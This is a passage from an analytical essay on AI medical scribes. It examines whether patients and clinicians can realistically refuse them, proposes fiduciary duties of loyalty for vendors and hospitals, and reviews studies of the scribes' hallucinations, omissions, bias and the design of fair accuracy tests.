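*Moore* also shows the limits of ordinary fiduciary law, because a doctor who disclosed the conflict and got the patient's consent would usually have met the duty. If the patient couldn't refuse, that consent raises the original problem again, so supporters of the duties need some that patients can't sign away. *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963) is a precedent for this. A hospital had required a patient to give up his right to sue for negligence before it would admit him. The court that later decided *Moore*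 refused to enforce the agreement, partly because a patient who needs care is in no position to bargain.

Richards and Hartzog proposed extending the duty of loyalty to technology companies in "A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law" (2021). Under their proposal, a company that people trust with their data could not design its products or use the data in ways that conflict with those people's best interests. Software can't owe legal duties, so the duty would bind the company, but it would affect how the company built the software.

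A duty of loyalty could forbid a scribe vendor from keeping conversations for its own benefit. Abridge's privacy policy allows it to develop products with de-identified conversations, according to Proof News, though Kaiser says Abridge does not train its models on Kaiser patients' data. A patient's protection may therefore depend on what their health system negotiated. A duty of loyalty would give every patient the same minimum protection. It could also stop a hospital from passing recordings to a patient's employer, or a vendor from designing prompts that add diagnoses to the note just to increase payment.

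Kaiser also has a possible conflict of interest, because its venture capital arm has invested in Abridge. Kaiser says it keeps investment decisions separate from its other decisions. Under a rule as strict as the one for trustees, that assurance might not be enough, and Kaiser might have to sell the stake or have independent people choose the scribe.

In "A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries" (2019), the legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen objected to an earlier proposal of this kind for online platforms. They argued that company directors already owe loyalty to the company and its shareholders, and that a platform that earns money from its users' data can't easily serve both shareholders and users. The objection is weaker for scribe vendors, because hospitals pay them for the software. But patients may want something different from what the hospital wants, so lawmakers would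 have to state plainly that the duty to patients comes first.

Clinicians would get less from this approach because employees generally owe loyalty to their employers, not the other way round. The patient's and clinician's interests can also conflict, for instance if a patient wants to keep the recording as evidence of a mistake and the doctor wants it deleted. A therapist who wants protection from her employer would need a different kind of rule, such as a term in a union contract that bars managers from using recordings in disciplinary cases.

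### Protection without a veto

A duty that nobody can waive may seem paternalistic. A patient with a rare disease might want a vendor to learn from her visits, and a strict rule would stop her from agreeing to it. Supporters of the rule could let the hospital ask her separately, after the appointment, with nothing depending on her answer, because her consent would then be a real choice and would count.

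The philosopher Seana Shiffrin gave a more general reply in "Paternalism, Unconscionability Doctrine, and Accommodation" (2000). A court can refuse to enforce an exploitative contract because it doesn't want to help the stronger party take advantage of the weaker one, without judging that the weaker party was incapable of choosing. The argument applies when a clinic has made the scribe a condition of care, but not when a patient could easily have declined it.

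The loss of bargaining power is a more serious problem. A hospital that needs people's agreement has a reason to answer their questions and improve its terms. If it only has to meet a legal standard, it can simply tell them that it complies. Marcucci-Morris told American Community Media about something similar. She said that when the bargaining committee asked how Kaiser protected patients' privacy with the scribe, managers replied that the company was compliant and that checking the technology was not the therapists' job.

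Requests for consent can also reveal what an institution is doing. Moore became suspicious after the university asked him to sign a form giving it rights to his cells, and he took the form to a lawyer. If the university had not needed his signature, he might never have found out. A duty of loyalty does little for patients who don't know that a company has broken it, unless a regulator checks on their behalf.

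These problems are reasons to keep a right to refuse alongside the duties. A duty of loyalty would not stop a clinic from recording a patient if the recording served her care, so a patient who simply doesn't want a machine listening to her therapy needs to be able to say no. But the duties would still protect a patient who agreed because she didn't want to upset her doctor, or one who arrived at the hospital unconscious.

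## Whether patients and clinicians can refuse in practice

Whether a clinic relies on notice or asks for express consent, it assumes that patients who mind the scribe will object. Few patients do. Supporters of scribes infer that most patients accept them, while critics think that refusing is too hard. Clinicians' use of scribes is just as difficult to interpret.

### What patients in New York agreed to

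*Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care* (Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of consent to a scribe at NYU Langone Health, a large academic health centre in New York City. Between March and December 2024, the researchers emailed 34 clinicians in an early pilot, and 18 agreed to take part. The researchers watched these clinicians introduce the scribe to patients and interviewed them afterwards.

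The researchers recruited 103 patients separately through Dscout, a commercial research app. Participants had to be NYU Langone patients who said a clinician had used a scribe at one of their visits. Each received $30 for completing an anonymous 60-minute survey about their own visits and hypothetical situations.

After a brief explanation of the scribe, 84 of the 103 patients (81.6%) consented. When the explanation included details of the AI features, data storage and corporate involvement, 57 (55.3%) consented. The same patients evidently responded to both versions as sample wording in the survey, so their answers did not affect any real appointment.

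The gap of 27 patients is good evidence that some people who agree to a scribe after a short explanation would object to what the explanation leaves out. Other answers in the survey support this. Seventy-seven patients were comfortable with their doctor using a scribe, but 61 did not want the vendor to have their data. So at least 35 people held both views, even though a scribe normally works by sending the conversation to its vendor.

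The gap does not show that a quarter of patients in a clinic would change their minds. Lawrence and colleagues did not randomly assign people to see one explanation or the other, and those who saw the more detailed version second may have guessed that the researchers expected them to reconsider. That version also added several facts at once, so it is unclear whether the storage, the company or the AI put people off.

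The survey's methods could have made refusal look rarer or more common than it is. Patients who had always declined the scribe were unlikely to qualify. More than four in five respondents had a college degree and all spoke English, so the results provide little evidence about patients who would struggle to follow an explanation or challenge a doctor. But respondents could say no anonymously, which is easier than refusing in a consulting room. One physician in the study asked, "Who wants to say no to their doctor to their face?"

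### Why refusal rates are so low

Clinicians report far fewer refusals than the New York survey suggests. *Ambient AI in primary care* (Blease, Kharko and colleagues, 2026) reports an August 2025 survey of 1,003 British general practitioners (GPs), conducted through an online network for doctors. Of the 141 who used a scribe, 89 (63%) routinely asked patients for consent, and 79 of those 89 estimated that 10% of patients or fewer declined. The respondents were volunteers and early adopters, so they may have been unusually good at explaining the scribe or unusually keen on it.

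The lowest refusal rate comes from Kaiser Permanente in California, which used standard notices such as signs or a spoken explanation. Lawrence and colleagues cite an evaluation in which fewer than 0.5% of patients refused, across more than 2.5 million uses. The American Medical Association's *AI scribe saves doctors an hour at the keyboard every day* adds that patients could read a one-page handout and that clinicians obtained consent before using the scribe. If clinicians did this consistently, the rate wasn't low because patients were unaware of the scribe, but patients could still have agreed without learning what the New York patients learned from the longer explanation.

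Patients were more reluctant in *Patient Attitudes Towards Ambient Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Consultations* (Kathiramalai, Davis and Schaller, 2026), a questionnaire study of 55 adults in the waiting room of an English fracture clinic. Of the 54 who answered the questions about scribes, 26 said they were likely to opt in, 15 were neutral and 13 said they were unlikely to. Twelve preferred that clinicians not use AI at all. This preference was most common among people aged 60 or over (8 of 21), but the groups were too small to show whether age explained the difference.

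| Source | Who | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation cited by Lawrence and colleagues | Kaiser patients in California | Refusals in clinics | Under 0.5% |
| Blease and colleagues | Patients of 89 UK GPs who routinely asked | GPs' estimates of refusals | 10% or fewer, according to 79 of the GPs |
| Lawrence and colleagues | 103 patients in New York | No consent after a brief explanation, in a survey | 18.4% |
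| Kathiramalai and colleagues | 54 patients in an English fracture clinic | Unlikely to opt in, in a questionnaire | 24.1% |
| Lawrence and colleagues | The same 103 patients in New York | No consent after a detailed explanation, in a survey | 44.7% |

Patients refuse least often when they have to tell a clinician and most often when they answer anonymously and have more information. Critics would expect this pattern if refusing in person is hard. But the studies also differ in country, product, year and the question asked, so the comparison can't show that the clinician's presence caused the difference.

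Trust could also explain some of it. People can object on a questionnaire without consequences, then agree in the clinic because they trust the doctor who asks. Patients at the fracture clinic trusted doctors to use a scribe appropriately more than they trusted the health system to protect their data. Nineteen of the 54 said they would be more likely to agree if their clinician recommended the scribe, and six said they would be less likely. A patient who follows the doctor's recommendation may trust the doctor, be reluctant to disappoint them, or both, and it is difficult to tell which.

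Most people want the chance to refuse. The English patient watchdog Healthwatch commissioned a YouGov poll of 4,039 adults in April and reported the results in *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026). In the poll, 81% wanted health professionals to tell them about a scribe and ask for consent before using it. Another 11% did not want to give consent at each appointment but wanted to be able to opt out. Of those polled, 38% supported the government's plan to introduce scribes and 37% opposed it. The poll doesn't predict how many would refuse a scribe, because someone can oppose the national plan and still agree to their own GP using one.

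Patients can't refuse a scribe they don't know about. Nearly 90% of the poll's respondents who had seen a health professional in the past year did not know of any scribe being used, though many of those visits probably did not involve one. In the survey by Blease and colleagues, 52 of the 141 GPs who used a scribe did not routinely ask for consent. One said "it is just a scribing tool" and compared it to the Dictaphone they had always used for referral letters. A count of refusals misses any patients who would have refused if they had been asked.

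Low refusal rates are reasonable evidence that most patients who know about a scribe do not mind it enough to interrupt a visit, but much weaker evidence that patients would choose it if they had a full explanation and could refuse without inconveniencing anyone.

### What people do instead of refusing

A patient who doesn't want to refuse a scribe can keep quiet about whatever they don't want recorded. In the New York survey, 63.1% of patients said a scribe would not change how they behaved at a routine physical. But 35.0% expected to censor themselves when discussing mental health, 40.8% sexual health and 51.5% illegal activity.

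Of the 103 patients, 84 agreed after the brief explanation and 53 expected to censor themselves about illegal activity, so at least 34 must have done both. A clinic could therefore record consent from a third of such patients without learning about, for example, drug use that affects which medicines are safe for them.

The figure was lower in the fracture clinic, where 16 of 54 patients said a scribe would make them less open about their concerns and 24 disagreed. That question did not name a sensitive subject, and patients with a broken wrist may not have one in mind. The subject seems to matter. In the Healthwatch poll, 48% of adults said they would be comfortable with a scribe at a routine health check, but only 28% when discussing mental health and 23% when discussing domestic abuse.

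These figures all describe what people expect to do or feel. Some might forget about the scribe once the conversation starts. Others might have held back even without a scribe, because they don't want the subject in their medical record at all. Doctors can't easily observe self-censorship, because a patient who leaves something out may look the same as one with nothing to tell.

The closest evidence about behaviour comes from *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* (Huang, Jelich and colleagues, 2026), a study of 17 family doctors in Toronto in autumn 2024. The researchers shadowed five of the doctors at work, asked the other 12 to demonstrate how they used a scribe, and interviewed all 17. Seven doctors described patients who seemed to reconsider what to disclose because of the scribe. One recalled a man who did not want a very sensitive issue recorded, even after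 the doctor promised to delete the recording. Another recalled a patient who agreed to the scribe at the start and later asked for it to be turned off.

These patients managed to refuse, at least for part of the visit. The doctors could only suspect that others had held back, and the researchers did not interview patients. Healthwatch received more direct evidence from a patient who learned only afterwards that the GP had used a scribe, and who wrote, "I certainly would not have shared some of what I did". Healthwatch's 44 stories came from people who chose to write in, so they show that this happens but not how often.

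Doctors also avoid refusals by not asking. When an appointment was very sensitive and the patient was new to the scribe, one Toronto doctor usually worked without it, because asking might add to the patient's stress. "I usually just don't bring it up", the doctor said. Some clinicians in New York similarly relied on a "gut feeling" about which patients would dislike the scribe.

Doctors who choose not to use the scribe with patients they think would object are often being considerate, and their choice shows that they could still write a note themselves. But it also lowers the refusal rate, because the patients most likely to say no are never asked. Doctors can also guess wrong, and a patient who seems relaxed may mind a great deal. The Toronto researchers could not compare these visits with recorded ones because they left the room whenever a doctor decided not to use the scribe.

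### Whether clinicians choose the scribe

The strongest evidence that doctors want scribes is how quickly they adopt them. *AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare* (Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research paper, followed 1,868 physicians in a large American health network that gave them access to Abridge's scribe at different times. Within a month of getting access, 56% had created a first note with it, and nearly all had within fourteen months. Aslim and colleagues treat this as "revealed preference", meaning that people's choices show what they value.

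A first note shows only that a doctor tried the scribe. On average, physicians used it in 71% of the months after they got access. Primary care physicians reached about 80 to 100 notes a month, but other specialists reached only 20 to 25. Physicians kept the AI-generated note in 29% of sessions. Many doctors in this network were evidently still documenting some visits without the scribe, so they still had that option despite "near-universal" adoption.

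Adoption figures are also convincing evidence of doctors' preferences only if those who decline the scribe keep similar working conditions and pay. Aslim and colleagues explain that American physicians often receive a bonus that depends largely on how much work they bill. A doctor can still refuse the scribe, but may then earn less than colleagues who use it to see more patients, and adoption figures don't measure that difference in pay.

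Some clinicians in Britain have been able to stop using an AI scribe. In *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe* (2026), Cresswell, Rose and colleagues studied a National Health Service pilot in the English Midlands through interviews with 45 people and 16 hours of observation. Some primary care staff gave up the scribe before the study ended because it had limited functions, its text was inaccurate and its templates were hard to change. They had temporary licences and could return to their old way of working, which most GPs found quick.

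Stopping seems common among British GPs more generally. Barts Charity's *4 in 10 GPs use AI scribes despite concerns* (2026) describes a survey of 598 GPs by researchers at Queen Mary University of London. In the survey, 40% were using a scribe and another 23% had used one in the past, so more than a third of those who had ever used one had stopped. Current users turned it on for an average of 60% of their consultations.

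The survey's headline figures don't show why people stopped using scribes. Some may have lost access, since NHS England told organisations in June 2025 to stop using scribes that were not registered as medical devices. GPs also have more freedom than most clinicians. In the survey by Blease and colleagues, just over half of the GPs who used a scribe were partners or principals, who help run their own practices. Their freedom to stop is weak evidence that a nurse or therapist could stop using software a manager chose.

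Evidence of pressure from managers is weaker. One side in a labour dispute alleges that Kaiser managers steer therapists towards the scribe when those therapists are under investigation for late notes. Permanente Medicine, which represents Kaiser's physician groups, reports milder encouragement. In an evaluation of 7,260 of its physicians, the heaviest users saved two and a half times as much time per note as those who used the scribe less. The evaluation concluded that more physicians should be encouraged to use it.

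That conclusion doesn't follow from the comparison alone, because doctors who save the most time have the most reason to keep using the scribe. A doctor who already types quickly might gain little from using it more.

Pressure could also come from fuller schedules. In Healthcare Dive's *Could artificial intelligence increase clinician burden?*, Rachel Wilkes of the records company Meditech says that some organisations want to fill the time saved with more visits, and calls this "an organizational decision". In the network that Aslim and colleagues studied, physicians with access to the scribe had five or six more appointments a month. Managers may have filled their schedules, or the doctors may have chosen to see more patients, perhaps for the bonus. KFF Health News wrote in January 2026 that it was still mostly unclear whether doctors would use the time for better visits or just more of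 them.

### Who does the extra work after a refusal

Besides the work of writing a note by hand, doctors need time to explain the scribe. One Toronto doctor, who worked at a rural walk-in clinic, needed two to five minutes to explain it to a new patient in a visit of 10 to 15 minutes. That doctor falls furthest behind when a patient asks several questions and then says no, because the doctor loses five minutes and still has to type the note. Doctors therefore have a reason to keep the explanation short, and the New York results suggest that a short explanation also gets more patients to agree.

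The extra work depends on how many patients refuse. Nearly half of the scribe users in the survey by Blease and colleagues saw 26 to 30 patients a day. For a doctor who sees 28, Kaiser's refusal rate would mean about one manual note every seven working days. A 10% rate would mean about three a day, and the New York rate after the detailed explanation would mean 12 or 13.

A clinic that plans for one refusal a week has little reason to leave time for manual notes. If a second patient refuses that week, the doctor has to find time to write the note and may start pressing patients to agree. Refusals then stay low partly because the clinic expected few. This is only a plausible explanation, since none of these studies measured how clinics plan for refusals.

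Clinics need a way to document visits without the scribe even if everyone agrees to use it. One doctor in the New York study said three-quarters of their patients spoke Spanish, which the product did not support. Another had a patient with a heavy accent who asked whether the scribe would understand him. The doctor didn't know and left it off. Some of the Toronto doctors dictated a summary after visits in other languages. Newer products handle more languages, and Abridge's now supports 28, but a clinic will still have visits that its scribe can't document.

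Writing the note without the scribe may also take less extra time than the average time saving suggests. In the Midlands pilot, clinicians and medical secretaries spent time cutting irrelevant detail from the scribe's summaries, adding what it had missed and copying text into the record. Cresswell and colleagues found that this work offset the scribe's expected gains. A patient's refusal might add almost no work for a GP who types brief notes during the visit, but it would add much more for a specialist who writes long letters.

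### A study that could settle the question

To test whether low refusal rates mean that patients accept AI scribes, researchers could randomly vary what patients are told and whether doctors have time to write notes by hand. In a clinic that already uses a scribe, half the patients would get the usual short explanation, and half would also learn where the audio goes, how long the company keeps it and who can use it. On randomly chosen days, the clinic would schedule enough time for doctors to write notes by hand, and staff would tell patients that declining would not shorten their visit or delay anyone else.

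If few patients refused even with the full explanation and an easy manual route, critics would have to accept that most people don't mind the scribe. If refusals rose mainly with the longer explanation, the clinic's patients had been agreeing without knowing enough. If refusals rose mainly on days with more time, patients had been agreeing to avoid causing trouble, or doctors had been pressing them. The researchers could also vary who asks, since one New York patient suggested having the front desk do it to reduce the pressure on patients.

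Such a study would not have to be very large. If about 5% of patients normally refuse, roughly 430 patients in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 10%. If 0.5% normally refuse, as at Kaiser, the same chance of detecting a rise to 1% would take about 4,700 in each group. Both numbers would have to be higher in practice, because patients who see the same doctor on the same day are likely to have similar experiences.

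Measuring self-censorship would require another comparison. Among patients who agree to the scribe, researchers could randomly leave it off for half and tell those patients that they are not being recorded. Doctors would ask everyone the same questions about alcohol, drugs, mood and safety at home. Random assignment should make the two groups otherwise similar, so if recorded patients reported fewer problems, the scribe would probably be making them less open.

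The same approach would work for clinicians. A health system could randomly choose some departments and give clinicians there who write their own notes enough time to do so, with no loss of pay and no change in their targets. If nearly all the clinicians kept using the scribe, the adoption figures would be good evidence that they want it. If many stopped, their earlier use had depended on their schedules. Researchers would also need to record who wrote each manual note and when, to check that the extra time was enough and that nobody was finishing notes at home.

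## How accurate the notes are

Patients who cannot refuse a scribe are also exposed to its mistakes. An error such as a wrong drug or a missing allergy stays in the chart, where the next doctor may act on it. Clinicians who cannot refuse have to sign notes they didn't write and take responsibility for any errors. A clinic has a stronger case for requiring scribes if they write better notes than busy doctors do. If the notes are worse, especially for some patients more than others, the people least able to refuse may bear most of the risk.

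### Four kinds of error

A hallucination can be a whole passage of invented findings. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial scribes and found that two described physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations. In one call the clinician said that an examination wasn't possible, but the note still had an examination section describing the patient's rash.

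An omission can be just as serious. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a Californian pilot in which doctors reported a draft that left out a CT scan the doctor had discussed.

A wrong fact is something discussed in the visit that the draft records incorrectly. In one of the consultations Fox and colleagues used, the clinician told the patient to take up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day. The note gave the dose as 500 mg, half the maximum single dose the clinician had stated.

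Misattribution means assigning a fact to the wrong person or source. In the Californian pilot, one draft listed a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's own.

Some errors are hard to classify. In another of the consultations, a clinician proposed a thumb splint but immediately switched to a wrist brace, and one scribe recorded the thumb splint as applied. The software didn't make up the splint, because the clinician had mentioned it, but the patient never got one.

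The strangest errors are often the least dangerous because they are easy to notice. *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, an account from a Dutch clinic, describes a scribe that turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into "plantenzorg", which means plant care. A doctor could more easily miss an error like one that Fox and colleagues found, where the draft replaced a patient's ibuprofen with nifedipine, a blood pressure drug.

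### The Veterans Health Administration study

The largest test of several AI scribes on the same visits comes from the Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals and clinics for American veterans. Ashok Reddy and colleagues published it in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in April 2026. According to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026), they gave audio recordings of five simulated primary care visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians, including physicians, pharmacists and nurse care managers. Thirty raters then scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them.

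The five visits were a pharmacy consultation, a nurse's follow-up of a patient with heart failure, and appointments for chest pain, back pain and newly diagnosed diabetes. Two included accented speech, one had background noise, and in one the speakers wore masks.

Raters used a modified version of the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9), which gives up to five points for each of ten qualities. Accuracy is only one of the ten, which also include thoroughness, organisation, usefulness, brevity and freedom from hallucination.

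The human notes scored higher in all five cases. The gap was largest in the back pain visit, which had background noise. Clinicians averaged 43.8 points out of 50 in that visit and the AI scribes averaged 20.3, or about two out of five for each quality. Across the study, the scribes lagged especially far behind on thoroughness, organisation and usefulness, and the gaps were wider in the visits with noise or masks, according to The Hospitalist.

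A PDQI-9 score isn't a count of errors, so a tidy note that lists the wrong drug could score higher than a messy but correct one. In *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, researchers rated notes from six scribes used in Canada as good to excellent but repeatedly found omissions. Raters can also disagree widely. Fox and colleagues cite a 2017 study of emergency department notes in which two ratings of the same note had a correlation of only 0.07, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The Veterans study had six raters for each note, which makes its averages steadier, and the 23.5-point gap is too large to be explained by strict raters.

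The comparison was fair in one respect, because the clinicians worked from the same audio as the software and couldn't see the patient either. But they had no patients waiting, so their notes may have been better than usual. NEJM Clinician reports three human note-takers per visit. That doesn't quite fit a total of 18, but it means each comparison depended on very few people.

The raters also saw the scribes' drafts before anyone had edited them, so the study shows how much correction some drafts need. It doesn't show that patients of doctors with scribes end up with worse records, because in a clinic a doctor should correct the draft before signing it. The Hospitalist adds that contracts prevented the researchers from interpreting the results for specific vendors, so a hospital can't use the study to find out whether its own scribe did badly.

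### Ontario's test of 20 vendors

The Auditor General of Ontario examined how the province had tested scribes before approving them. Supply Ontario, the province's procurement agency, gave every vendor that bid the same two recordings of simulated conversations between a patient and a health professional. The vendors ran the recordings through their software and submitted the notes. Medical professionals from OntarioMD and the provincial agency Ontario Health assessed the notes, and the auditor reviewed their comments on the 20 approved vendors.

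Notes from 12 of the 20 scribes listed a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Seventeen scribes missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two conversations, and six of these missed such details in both. Nine scribes fabricated content, such as a referral for therapy or an order for blood tests. Some notes included the phrase "no masses found", although nobody in the recording had discussed masses.

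These figures count vendors whose notes had a problem, not errors per note, and two conversations are too few to show how often a scribe makes mistakes. If anything, the test may have overstated the scribes' accuracy, because vendors produced the notes on their own premises. The auditor warned that vendors could have run a recording several times or altered the result, although they had to attest that the notes were unedited.

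Accuracy also counted for little in the decision. It was worth 20 of the 530 points, or 4%, while a vendor's presence in Ontario was worth 159. Accuracy had no minimum score, so a vendor could have scored zero on it and still been approved. The auditor advised Supply Ontario to give accuracy, security and bias more weight. Supply Ontario rejected that advice, saying that its mandatory and scored criteria together already gave them enough weight, but it agreed to set minimum scores in future.

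Defenders of the programme reply that the test is out of date. Will Falk, a consultant who has written about AI in Canadian health care, told Canadian Healthcare Technology (*Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes*, 2026) that the test covered scribes from 2024 and that better ones have appeared since. He also said that scribes "probably still do" hallucinate, and that every serious clinic expects its doctors to review the notes. Participants in the C.D. Howe Institute's June meeting also said that the tools change quickly, and concluded that they need regular re-evaluation.

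As Falk points out, the Ontario results can't show how accurate a scribe is in late 2026. The claim that scribes have improved also needs evidence, and the newest study is only partly reassuring. Fox and colleagues ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through their three scribes in June and August 2026, which produced 565 notes. AI models listed possible errors, and a panel of AI models then tried to refute each one. In 31.3% of the notes, there was at least one error that the panel did not refute. The figure was 24.8% after excluding invented names, sexes and dates, which a scribe connected to the patient's record might have got right.

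One author, a physician, checked 21 of the surviving errors and agreed with 20, and an independent clinician agreed with all 12 in another sample. The authors sell tools for evaluating AI, so they have an interest in finding that scribes need evaluation, though they have published their instructions to the models and the evidence for each error. They didn't name the products, so readers can't tell whether the scribes Ontario approved have improved, but scribes were clearly still putting wrong drugs in notes after 2024.

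### Notes from real visits

Studies of real patients matter more than simulated visits, which can be unusually hard or unusually tidy. At the University of California, Davis, 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes in July and August 2024. They rated 356 of the drafts, usually on the day of the visit. Taylor and colleagues report that 18% of these drafts had an omission, 11.5% had a hallucination, and 9.3% misreported something from the conversation or attributed it to the wrong person. Physicians found no problem worth marking down in about two-thirds of the drafts.

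The physicians also rated how much harm each error could do if nobody corrected it. They found an error that could cause serious or imminent harm in 19 drafts, or 5.3%. At that rate, a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would get about one such draft daily. One draft included an instruction for a patient with ankle pain to start aspirin, which the doctor had not proposed. Another recorded diabetes in a patient who didn't have it.

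The true rate could be higher, because the physicians relied on memory rather than a recording, and a doctor who has forgotten a remark won't notice that it is missing. The physicians were also volunteers using a single product that is now more than two years old.

Other studies of real care are more favourable. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared 18 pairs of notes from outpatient appointments, one by the clinician and one by the scribe. The scribe's notes averaged 37.06 points out of 40 and the clinicians' 34.6. The scribe scored higher on thoroughness but 0.17 points lower on accuracy. This is plausible because a fuller note contains more statements that can be wrong, but with only 18 pairs, such a small difference could easily be chance.

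*Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a review, cites a study of 710 emergency department visits in which Abridge's scribe produced notes similar in quality to human scribes' notes for adults but worse for children. A parent often speaks for a sick child, which may make it harder for software to work out who has the symptom. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, clinicians who audited random notes of their own called hallucinations and omissions infrequent. Clinicians in a randomised trial reported significant inaccuracies "occasionally", but such descriptions are hard to compare with error counts.

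### Whose words the scribe gets wrong

Average accuracy can hide large differences between patients. Speech recognition is trained on recordings, and it tends to work best for people who sound like the speakers in them. In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020), Koenecke and colleagues tested five leading commercial systems on interviews with Americans and found that they got 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Those systems are old, and a language model can sometimes use context to correct a garbled transcript. But it may also put in the wrong words and produce a sentence that still reads well.

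Tests of scribes have done little to establish how large the problem is now. The Veterans study included accents in two visits, but those visits also differed from the others in medical content, so the results can't isolate the accents' effect. Supply Ontario asked vendors to describe how they controlled bias but did not ask for test results. Rebecca Andrews, a physician at UConn Health, said in TechTarget's *AI scribe note quality under question as adoption grows* that scribes could worsen existing gaps in care if they work well only for certain patients. She also pointed out that "do" and "don't" sound very similar.

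When a patient needs an interpreter, a scribe can also copy the interpreter's errors into the note. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two scribes on simulated visits containing 20 interpreter errors. One scribe repeated 11 of them and the other 12. In ten of the 20, the interpreter had misreported what the patient said, and one scribe repeated eight of these while the other repeated all ten. A doctor who doesn't speak the patient's language would probably repeat many of these errors too, so they aren't all the software's fault. But a patient would be wrong to assume that recording the visit ensures the note reflects their own words.

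The best-known evidence on speech impairments comes from a general transcription model, not a scribe. In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke and colleagues tested OpenAI's Whisper on recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. In about 1% of the audio segments, the transcript included whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. This happened more often when the recording contained long pauses, which are common in aphasia. Newer models may handle pauses better, but the Veterans study tested accents, noise and masks, not impaired speech.

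These gaps matter most where a clinic makes the scribe a condition of care. A man with slurred speech after a stroke needs to know how well the scribe works for him, even if the clinic cites a low average error rate to justify the rule. If the vendor can't tell him, he has a good reason to decline.

### What clinicians get wrong without a scribe

Clinicians' own notes are often incomplete. For *How accurate is the medical record?* (2020), Weiner and colleagues sent actors with hidden recorders to see 36 doctors, who didn't know which patients were actors. The researchers compared the notes from 105 visits with the recordings and found 636 errors, and nine in ten notes had at least one. In 455 of the errors, the doctor had left out something that came up in the visit, an average of more than four omissions per note. In the other 181, the doctor had recorded something that didn't happen.

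Clinicians seem especially likely to leave out emotional problems. *Changes in psychiatric documentation and treatment in primary care* compared groups of about 5,000 primary care notes. Notes written with an AI scribe scored higher for psychiatric content than notes by human scribes or by clinicians working alone. On a measure of negative emotions, the AI-scribe notes averaged 2.05 and the clinicians' own notes 1.57. The AI-scribe notes were about 70% longer than the clinicians' own, so some of the extra content may be padding. The study's scores don't show whether the extra content was correct.

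More complete notes are not better for everyone. A fuller note could lead to treatment for a patient with untreated depression. But a patient who mentions her low mood in passing may have counted on the doctor not to write it down, and many patients in New York expected to hold back about mental health if a scribe was running.

In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), Fox, Markham and colleagues examined clinician-written notes from two public research collections of simulated visits. An AI audit found that all 98 notes differed materially from the transcript, with an average of 10.7 discrepancies per note in the first collection and 7.1 in the second. More than half of the discrepancies in the first collection were missing facts. Some of these omissions would not bother a doctor, because a good note should be short.

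In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, the scribe company Suki compared its AI scribe's notes with notes that physicians wrote from recordings of the same 97 visits. Reviewers marked hallucinations in 31% of the scribe's notes and 20% of the physicians' notes. Suki has little reason to exaggerate its own product's errors, so the finding that its scribe did worse is fairly credible. But the reviewers may have defined hallucinations broadly, since they marked them in a fifth of the physicians' notes.

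These studies make it hard to defend a rule that scribes must be error-free, since notes that clinicians write themselves also contain errors. But the studies don't show that a clinician who accepts a scribe's draft gets a better record than one who writes the note.

### Why the rates can't be averaged

Several of these studies report the share of notes with at least one error, so it is tempting to combine them.

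| Source | Notes | Who or what judged them | Share with at least one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues | 356 AI drafts from real visits | The doctor who saw the patient | 32% |
| Fox and colleagues | 565 AI drafts from recorded or scripted consultations | A panel of AI models told to refute doubtful errors | 31.3% |
| Fox and colleagues | 115 of the same AI drafts | One AI model told to keep anything worth correcting | 96.5% |
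| Weiner and colleagues | 105 notes by clinicians | Researchers with hidden recordings | 90% |
| Fox and colleagues | 98 notes by clinicians | An AI audit against the transcript | 100% |

The first two results probably agree by coincidence. Taylor and colleagues asked busy doctors what they had noticed, while Fox and colleagues searched every note with software and then threw out most of what it found. The second and third rows show how much the standard matters. The strict panel found an error in 27.8% of the 115 drafts, while nearly all of them had one under the lenient instruction. The 31.3% for scribes and the 100% for clinicians don't show that scribes are three times as reliable, because the two audits checked for different things.

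Studies also report error rates in different units, such as per sentence or per note. In one study that Fox and colleagues cite, doctors checked 12,999 sentences written by a language model and found hallucinations in 1.47% of them. If each note had 40 sentences and hallucinations fell at random, about 45% of notes would contain at least one, so a vendor could truthfully advertise either number.

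A scribe with a low error rate can also make a serious error. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, a scribe that used video as well as sound got 2% of 2,160 items wrong in simulated medication histories. One of its errors was to record a prawn allergy as no known allergies.

AI scribes first turn speech into text, and the accuracy of this step varies greatly with the setting. *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition*, a review, found word error rates of 7.4% for general dictation and about 25% in mental health care. Accuracy measured with a doctor dictating alone is therefore a poor guide to accuracy in a therapy session.

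NHS England requires organisations to get the supplier's rate of errors and omissions before they adopt a scribe. This is sensible, but the rate means little unless the supplier also explains what it counted as an error or omission, whose notes were checked, and who checked them.

### What a fair test would need

A fair test would compare an AI scribe's notes with the notes they replace, on the same visits and by the same rules. Researchers could record ordinary appointments with patients' express consent. The current version of the scribe would draft a note, and the doctor would write another without seeing the draft, in the time the clinic normally allows. Reviewers who didn't know how either note was written would compare both with the recording. They would also need to check the AI draft after a doctor had edited it, because the edited version goes into the chart.

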